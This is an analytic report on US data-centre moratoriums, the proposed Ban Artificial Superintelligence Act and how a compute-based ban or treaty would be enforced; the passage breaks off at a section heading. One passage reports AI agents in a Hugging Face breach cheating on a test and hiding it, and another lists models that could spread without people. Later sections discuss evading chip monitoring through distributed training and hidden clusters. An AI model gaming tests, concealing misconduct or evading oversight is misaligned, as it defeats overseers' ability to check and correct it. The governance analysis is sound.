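Three hundred local governments are less than 1 percent of the country's roughly 38,000 counties, cities and townships. Most of those places would never attract a large data centre, so the bans must cover a larger share of the suitable land, but the number of moratoriums cannot show how much larger.

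Voters have been even more hostile than councils. In 2026 they approved 33 of 34 measures restricting data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them. Hunter attributes all these votes to 3 November, but Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 28 restrictive measures that day, of which voters approved 27 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The other six passed earlier in the year. The only restrictive measure to fail was a review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota.

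Of the 41 measures on 3 November, 27 passed, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, including seven of the 13 that favoured data centres. Ohio alone had 21 measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out any site big enough to train a frontier model.

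These towns are not a random sample. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so opponents had often organised before anyone voted. But national polling suggests that other towns would vote similarly. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by Hunter, 71 percent of adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed.

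### What residents object to

Gallup's respondents most often cited the water and energy that data centres use, followed by quality of life, utility bills and pollution, particularly noise. The DIGS lab found similar reasons in the moratoriums. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

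The worry about electricity bills has some basis. In June, Fortune (2026) cited studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by about 3 to 15 percent.

Anxiety about the consequences of AI itself is one reason data centres have become so unpopular, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Some places have also paused projects before receiving any applications for them. One is Boise, Idaho, which adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the midterms, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Its mayor still gave local reasons, such as protecting natural resources.

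### How much capacity the bans have stopped

Three organisations have tried to count the projects that local opposition has stopped or delayed. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports the research firm Relae's count of projects that community pushback stopped. Data Center Watch also includes delays, which makes its totals larger. Its first-quarter figures appear in its own *Q1 2026*, and its second-quarter figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

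| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| McLaren | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

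Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so even the recent total is uncertain by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its figures are too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. If spread evenly over four years, it comes to $65 billion a year, or about 8 percent of the $800 billion or more that Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed even without protest, since developers often propose more sites than they expect to build.

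The money is harder to convert into computing capacity. A large AI data centre costs very roughly $12 billion per gigawatt without its chips and $50 billion with them, and announcements often leave unclear whether chips are included. The cancelled projects could therefore amount to about 5 gigawatts or more than 20. For 2025, Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports a direct estimate that the 25 cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, compared with a forecast of 106 gigawatts of American data-centre demand by 2035.

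Meanwhile, the industry is growing faster than ever. The property firm JLL found that companies took up a record 25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in North America in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (ServerNews, 2026). Its rival CBRE, which counts more narrowly, put total capacity in the main American markets at only 10.9 gigawatts, with 1.4 percent of it vacant (Vincent, 2026). In May the credit-rating firm Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large American cloud companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

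*US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* (Morales, 2026) reports a forecast that American capacity will nearly double by 2028 despite the bans, and nearly triple if sites at risk of delay are included. If that is right, about half of the possible growth is at risk. But local opposition is only one of the risks. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) finds that such constraints delay more projects than moratoriums do. Data Center Watch itself has cautioned against attributing delays to opposition alone.

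It is also too early to see most of the bans' effect. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that moratoriums will not slow projects already under way. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so one that a town refused in the summer of 2026 would have opened in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. The figures for 2026 therefore show that the bans have not yet stopped the industry from growing, but they cannot show whether the bans will slow AI.

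Even a real shortage of data-centre space might do little to slow frontier AI. Companies would compete for the available space, and the leading labs can outbid most other customers. Higher prices would probably push out smaller firms and less valuable uses first. The labs might have to offer less AI to their customers, but they could keep enough computers to train the next model.

### Where blocked projects go

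A ban in one town slows AI only if the developer cannot easily build somewhere else. The AI Now Institute says developers have sometimes responded to opposition by targeting neighbouring districts with weaker protections. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same air and water.

The importance of leakage depends on the share of places that refuse. Suppose a share *p* of places refuse, a developer tries suitable sites one at a time, and each refusal wastes nine months. The developer then meets an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) refusals before an acceptance.

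| Share of places that refuse | Average refusals | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2 months |
| 50% | 1 | 9 months |
| 80% | 4 | 3 years |
| 95% | 19 | 14 years |

The delay is short until most places refuse, and then it rises steeply. Developers can shorten it by applying in several places at once. If 80 percent of places refuse and a developer applies in four at once, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one accepts, and the average delay falls from three years to about six months. The nine-month figure is invented. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. The overall refusal rate is lower because some projects meet no opposition, so the country is probably still in the upper half of the table.

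The published totals do not measure leakage, because they count cancelled projects without tracking whether the developers built elsewhere. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in data-centre construction, according to Vincent, but companies may have moved there for power or cheaper land. To measure leakage, researchers would have to match each cancelled project with what the same company built afterwards, and companies rarely disclose enough to allow this.

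Singapore offers a clearer precedent for leakage between countries. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity. By the time it lifted the pause in 2022, developers had begun building across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Johor has since become one of the largest data-centre hubs in South-East Asia. American companies are already building in the Gulf states and elsewhere, though they had other reasons to do so before the moratoriums spread. Moving large numbers of chips abroad requires the American government's consent, which gives it some control over leakage that Singapore lacked.

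### The response from Washington and the states

President Trump has tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14318, which directs federal agencies to hurry environmental reviews and permits for data-centre projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, but the order does not grant local permits. In August 2026 he wrote that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor", as Hunter reports.

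Congress went further after the midterms with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House passed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 and Trump signed two days later. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that he presented the act as a way to compete with China. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that the act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

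The law leaves the towns' veto in place. But if a shortage of electricity holds up more projects than moratoriums do, the law might add more data-centre capacity by easing that shortage than all the bans remove. That would take some years, since power lines and gas plants are slow to build even with permits.

The law also addresses residents' main complaint by requiring data centres to pay for their own grid connections, so that households do not have to. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supported it, said it would end "data center free-loading", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Some companies had already offered similar terms. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks.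 These concessions cost the industry little, since a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips loses far more by leaving them unused than by paying for a power line.

Blum reports that labour groups also praised the law's passage, joining industry in calling it a way to get the country building again. This fits the building unions' general support for data centres, but they may not fight every local ban, because many of their members could work on other projects and also pay electricity bills. Still, the unions give data centres organised supporters in both parties, and at council meetings workers can respond to neighbours' concerns about disturbed sleep by describing the jobs they would lose.

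New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centres. It can last up to a year and applies to facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. Heatmap refers to a state-level moratorium in Texas, a far more important place to build. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project that offered jobs at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

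A bill in Georgia would forbid local governments to permit data centres until December 2028, even in counties that want them. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of moratoriums up to April, found state legislatures considering both laws that would override local moratoriums and laws that would authorise them. An override is the most serious threat to the local veto. Germany's federal government had to go to court to speed up the states' nuclear permits, but an American state that wants data centres can rewrite its own planning law. Its legislators would still have to face the voters who passed the bans.

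### When the moratoriums expire

Many of the moratoriums will lapse between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, according to Hunter. The DIGS lab found 196 moratoriums that local governments passed from June to August 2026. If they all last a year, they will expire within three months of one another. Memphis will have to decide earlier. Its council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then voted 7–5 on 20 October for a 135-day pause, which would end in early March if it began that day.

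Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, describes the moratoriums as mostly pauses while officials develop standards. Some of those standards will allow data centres with limits on noise and water use, while others will keep them out. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned any larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. Edmond has instead extended its pause to 30 June 2027.

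Fluvanna County in Virginia shows a third possibility. Developers there could build data centres in industrial zones without asking the county's elected board. According to *Virginia Moratoria* (2026), the board paused applications in September 2025 while staff drafted rules to require a special permit for each project, and the pause has since been replaced. A permit requirement can matter more than the moratorium that preceded it because, although it bans nothing, it gives opponents a hearing and a vote on every future project, much as German law let opponents fight a reactor at each stage of licensing.

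Permanent bans are easier to challenge in court than pauses. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, partly because it was temporary. A town that bans data centres permanently cannot make that argument. Pennsylvania courts have long required towns to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within their borders, so a complete ban there would be hard to defend. In *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the law firm WilmerHale notes that developers can bring a growing range of legal challenges.

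### From opposing a site to opposing AI

At Wyhl, residents feared the reactor itself, so opposition to the site easily became opposition to nuclear power. Opposition to a data centre does not become opposition to AI as easily, because moving the data centre to the next county satisfies residents who dislike the noise but does almost nothing for those who fear AI.

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is an attempt to join the two causes. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in June. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. People who object to data centres for any reason could support it, and the industry could resume construction only by accepting safety laws. A national moratorium would also prevent construction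 from shifting between states, though labs could keep training models in their existing data centres.

The bill has better prospects in the House than in March, because Democrats will control the chamber from January 2027. Some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, have urged a national moratorium on new data centres, according to a headline McLaren links to. But Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him would be difficult, because it would take two-thirds of both chambers and 46 House Democrats have just voted to speed up the power projects that data centres need.

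The new permitting law will give some indication of why people oppose data centres. If data centres start covering their own costs and most Americans still don't want one nearby, bills cannot have been the main reason. Water, noise or a general dislike of technology companies could still explain the opposition, so pollsters would have to ask people whether they would accept a quiet data centre that raised nobody's bills. Those who refused because of what the computers were for would be the most likely to join a movement to halt AI.

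## What a legal ban on advanced AI would have to enforce

A county can refuse a data centre, but it cannot stop the owner from training the same model somewhere else. A national ban on training could prevent that, and a bill now before Congress would impose one. But officials would have to define which training is banned and catch anyone who did it secretly. Even a perfectly enforced American ban would not bind China.

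### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders had cited July's breach at Hugging Face when he announced the bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the breach to find answers to a test assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

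The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system would count as superintelligence if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

The pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). This compute threshold is fairly low, since OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about twice as many operations to train. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before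 developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, who could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies.

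Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill under which violators could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

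Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

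The bill has poor prospects. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it, as he could the data-centre moratorium. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks this bill might attract some Republicans. Britain has a parallel campaign, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

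### Whether the bill already covers existing AI

Del Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would outlaw models the leading labs already have. Besides superintelligence, the bill bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to deceive humans. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

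Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the labs would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Schlangen also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research.

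Casar comes closest to answering this complaint when he says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That reassures a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but not the much larger number of people who use general models such as ChatGPT. A better defence would be that the sponsors want to cover existing models because, if these models already help to build their successors, a ban that waited for superintelligence would probably come too late.

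That defence makes the ban politically more difficult. A ban on possession would take existing products away from millions of customers, which a ban on development alone would not do. The sponsors could exempt models released before a certain date, but models with the traits they consider dangerous would then stay in use.

A skinny bill would have a similar problem with recursive self-improvement, which the full bill mentions only once and never defines. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write much of their code, so Congress would have to decide how much of this help to allow. Inspectors would then have to check how a company's staff use its models day to day, which is harder than checking the size of a training run.

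### How officials would police training

The most detailed plan for enforcing a halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

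The plan by Scher and colleagues has five parts, most of which a national ban would need too:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
2. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
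3. Governments find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They track new chips from the factory.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips in monitored sites are training new models or only running existing ones, which remains legal. They would at first need physical access, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the work.
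5. Governments forbid research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring.

The limit is a tenth of the one in the American bill. It is also lower than the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Both models are from 2025, and anyone can download them. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

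Under the 16-chip rule, someone could still secretly train a small model, but a much larger one would take years. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is close to the best an owner could expect, 16 chips would pass 10²² operations in about a week. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and 20 years to reach 10²⁵. Training a larger model quickly would take far more chips, which are harder to hide.

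### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A compute threshold limits computation in order to limit what a model can do. The two come apart because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations now will take

*C*/*g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Estimates of *g* run from 3 to 60, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

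| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until it fits under a limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

With a sixfold gain, reaching the capability takes only about 5 × 10²³ operations after three years, which is half the treaty's limit. Sixteen H100s can do roughly that many in a year, so someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could train the model without entering a monitored site.

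Governments could keep lowering the limit, but the rules would then apply to more and more people. To keep up with a sixfold gain each year, the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 5 × 10²² in three years, which would cover universities and small companies. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

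This is why they want to restrict research as well. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another jump that size would use up much of a threshold's safety margin with little warning.

A ban would slow progress as well, so the threshold would probably weaken more slowly than the table suggests, though nobody knows by how much. Companies found many of the past improvements by running experiments on large clusters, and they paid thousands of people to look for more. Under a ban, they wouldn't have the clusters and would have little reason to pay for the research.

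Research limits would be hard to enforce in a democracy. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge issued an injunction, but the government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A better training method may be even harder to suppress, because a few pages can describe it and a programmer can test it without uranium. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them. Inspectors could also require permitted training runs to use only approved methods.

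Developers might also split one large training run among many small sites. If 100 sites with 16 chips each could work together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in a week, instead of the two years a single site would need. Slow connections between sites currently waste much of that power, but companies are publishing ways to reduce the waste. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

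### Why a trained model is harder to contain

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few chips to run. Before the model is trained, a government enforcing a ban has to watch a small number of very large sites, but afterwards it has to watch every site that could hold a copy.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to copy. Those of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 100-megabit internet connection in under a day. Training also leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions of the weights. A company could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

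The American bill faces this difficulty because it requires the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could watch a company wipe its computers but could not know whether an employee or a foreign spy already had a copy. The bill's rule against precursor traits makes more sense given this problem, because it is meant to stop development before there is anything to destroy.

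Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to police both training and inference (the running of finished models). It would have to supervise even small clusters of chips and check that they ran only approved models. If rival states did not trust those checks, they might have to switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. People would then lose the AI they already use, which the rest of the plan is designed to avoid.

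### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, starts from the treaty design by Scher and colleagues, which he helped write. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later wanted to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so and grades each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Barnett's grade | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and spread without people |
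| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small sites; the failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring of chips; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; unwillingness to punish violators |

Barnett puts company lobbying and distrust between states, the obstacles sceptics usually stress, in the bottom row. All five developments in the top row are technical. If he is right, a movement could eventually win the political argument but find that no government could carry out its demand. He judges that eight of the 15 developments could directly lead to a catastrophically dangerous model, after which most of the remaining options disappear.

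The grades are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. Company influence may be much harder to reverse than he allows, because governments will still depend on investment in AI even if they curb lobbying. He does grade society's dependence on AI separately, as difficult to reverse. He admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. An opponent could reply that this argument would justify acting at any date, even long before there was any danger.

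That objection is weaker against the first steps Barnett recommends, because they require little sacrifice. Governments would record where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and make companies report what their models can do. None of this would stop AI development, so a government that opposes a halt could still agree to it.

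### Why enforcement may be feasible

Few companies make AI chips, and those companies depend on even fewer suppliers. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. Most of the computing on these chips also happens in large data centres. An H100 chip and its cooling use about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much power as a city. Satellites can see the buildings, and the local utility knows how much electricity they use.

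The number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the share they find. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, and inspectors find 99 percent of them. The remaining 200,000 would be enough to train a frontier model if one owner had them all. But they would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered them in one place would need as much electricity as a city.

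A ban would be easier to enforce against companies than against governments. A company training an illegal model would have to raise billions of dollars without telling investors what the money was for, and could not openly sell the result. Its engineers would risk 20 years in prison when they could earn good money legally. A government can pay for a secret project out of its military budget, needs no customers, and can keep inspectors out on grounds of national security.

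Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the power to track chips and interview researchers could help an authoritarian government. They respond to the last concern by arguing that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of it. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. To someone who thinks it is far away, the inspectors are the more immediate threat to liberty.

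### When each state would stop

An American ban would not stop Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Casar has said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

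A simple model shows when that objection holds. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build more powerful AI. If only one builds, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. If both build, neither gains a lead. Both countries suffer an expected harm, *H*, if either one builds. This harm rises by only a fifth if both build, because one dangerous system already threatens everybody. The table gives the results for A.

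| What the countries do | *H* = 10 | *H* = 50 | *H* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 20 | −20 | −170 |
| Only B builds | −40 | −80 | −230 |
| Both build | −12 | −60 | −240 |

When *H* is 10, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. Building gives A 20 instead of 0 if B stops, and −12 instead of −40 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −12, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

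When *H* is 50, A would rather stop if B has stopped, because building alone gives it −20. But if B builds, A prefers to build too, since −60 is better than −80. Each country would stop if it were sure the other had. This holds for any *H* between 30 and 150. Above 150, A should stop even if B keeps building.

In the middle case, the more harm A expects, the less certain it needs to be that B has stopped. When *H* is 50, A should stop if it thinks there is a better than even chance that B has. When *H* is 35, it needs to be 82 percent sure. Good inspections can therefore make up for scientists' failure to convince a government that AI is more dangerous, and vice versa.

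Countries can escape even the prisoner's dilemma if they can catch each other cheating. Suppose *H* is 10 and both have agreed to stop, but A secretly builds. If B finds out in time and resumes building, A gets −12 instead of 20. On average, cheating is worse for A than keeping the agreement if B's chance of finding out in time exceeds 62.5 percent. Detection has to be quick, though, especially if countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues would allow this, and admit that a country could then break out of the agreement quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but nobody could use today's AI in the meantime.

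The numbers are invented, and governments will disagree about *H* more than about anything else in the model. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead of China. His view fits the first column, while that of Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, fits the second or third.

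Other countries would have to stop as well. Scher and colleagues expect most to follow if the United States and China lead, with sanctions for those that refuse and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Barnett accepts that this could mean military force and that leaders might be unwilling to use it. They would have good reason not to use it against a country with nuclear weapons.

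### Treaties with inspectors and without them

The history of arms control offers some support for both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections while they deeply distrusted each other. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. START added inspections and data exchanges, and Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for AI.

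The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

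Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In the model's terms, they put B's chance of having stopped near zero, and without inspectors nobody could show them otherwise. Governments later negotiated an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. AI companies would probably make the same objections to inspectors in their data centres.

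A large data centre is more like a missile factory than a biological laboratory because it is expensive, conspicuous and distinctive. AI research is closer to biology, because forbidden work can look much like permitted work. The Soviet case also counts against an argument by Scher and Barnett that a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. The Soviet Union recruited far more people and kept most of the details hidden for about 15 years.

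A ban on advanced AI would also have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues credit that treaty, which has 191 parties, with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea left and built one. The world has so far survived those failures, but it might not survive even one failure to prevent superintelligence if the technology is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe.

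### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were talking about superintelligence but had not agreed to stop building it. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two sides set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump had complained that the word artificial "makes it sound fake".

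The leaders held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it. A treaty would need such a definition, as the dispute over the Sanders bill shows. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

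The military agreement extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements only limit how AI is used. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch.

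Trump's position is inconsistent with a halt. In the week of the September summit, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to keep America's lead. Some American politicians want him to go further with Xi. Sanders has urged the two leaders to ban superintelligence, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

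China's government has called for international cooperation on AI, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for the purpose, but it has not offered to stop developing frontier models. Because China is behind, it has a reason to favour a halt, which would stop the American lead from growing. It also has a reason to suspect that the Americans would propose a halt only to make their lead permanent.

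Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls are part of the treaty design by Scher and colleagues, which uses them to keep chips from countries that refuse to join. Using them against China could make an agreement harder to reach. They slow Chinese AI for now but push China to build its own chip industry. A ban would then have to track chips from factories that no American ally supplies. China could also reasonably see the controls as evidence that the United States intends to win the AI race rather than end it.

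## Whether only a revolution could stop AI

Since neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to stop building superintelligence, some people conclude that no existing state will ever stop AI, and that anyone who wants it stopped must first replace the people who run the state. Their argument has four steps:

1. States serve the owners of capital, or at least depend on their investment.
2. AI has become central to profits and to military power.
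3. Reforms can therefore limit how companies use AI, but no state will let a reform end its development.
4. So a halt requires a revolution that replaces those who hold state power.

Hardly anyone defends all four steps together. Most socialist writers accept the first two but want to take over AI rather than stop it. The best-known defender of the third, the American terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, blamed technology rather than capital.

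The argument also lacks a premise. Even if the first three steps are true, a revolution would stop AI only if the new rulers wanted to stop it and could keep foreign states from continuing to develop it.

### Socialists who want AI under new owners

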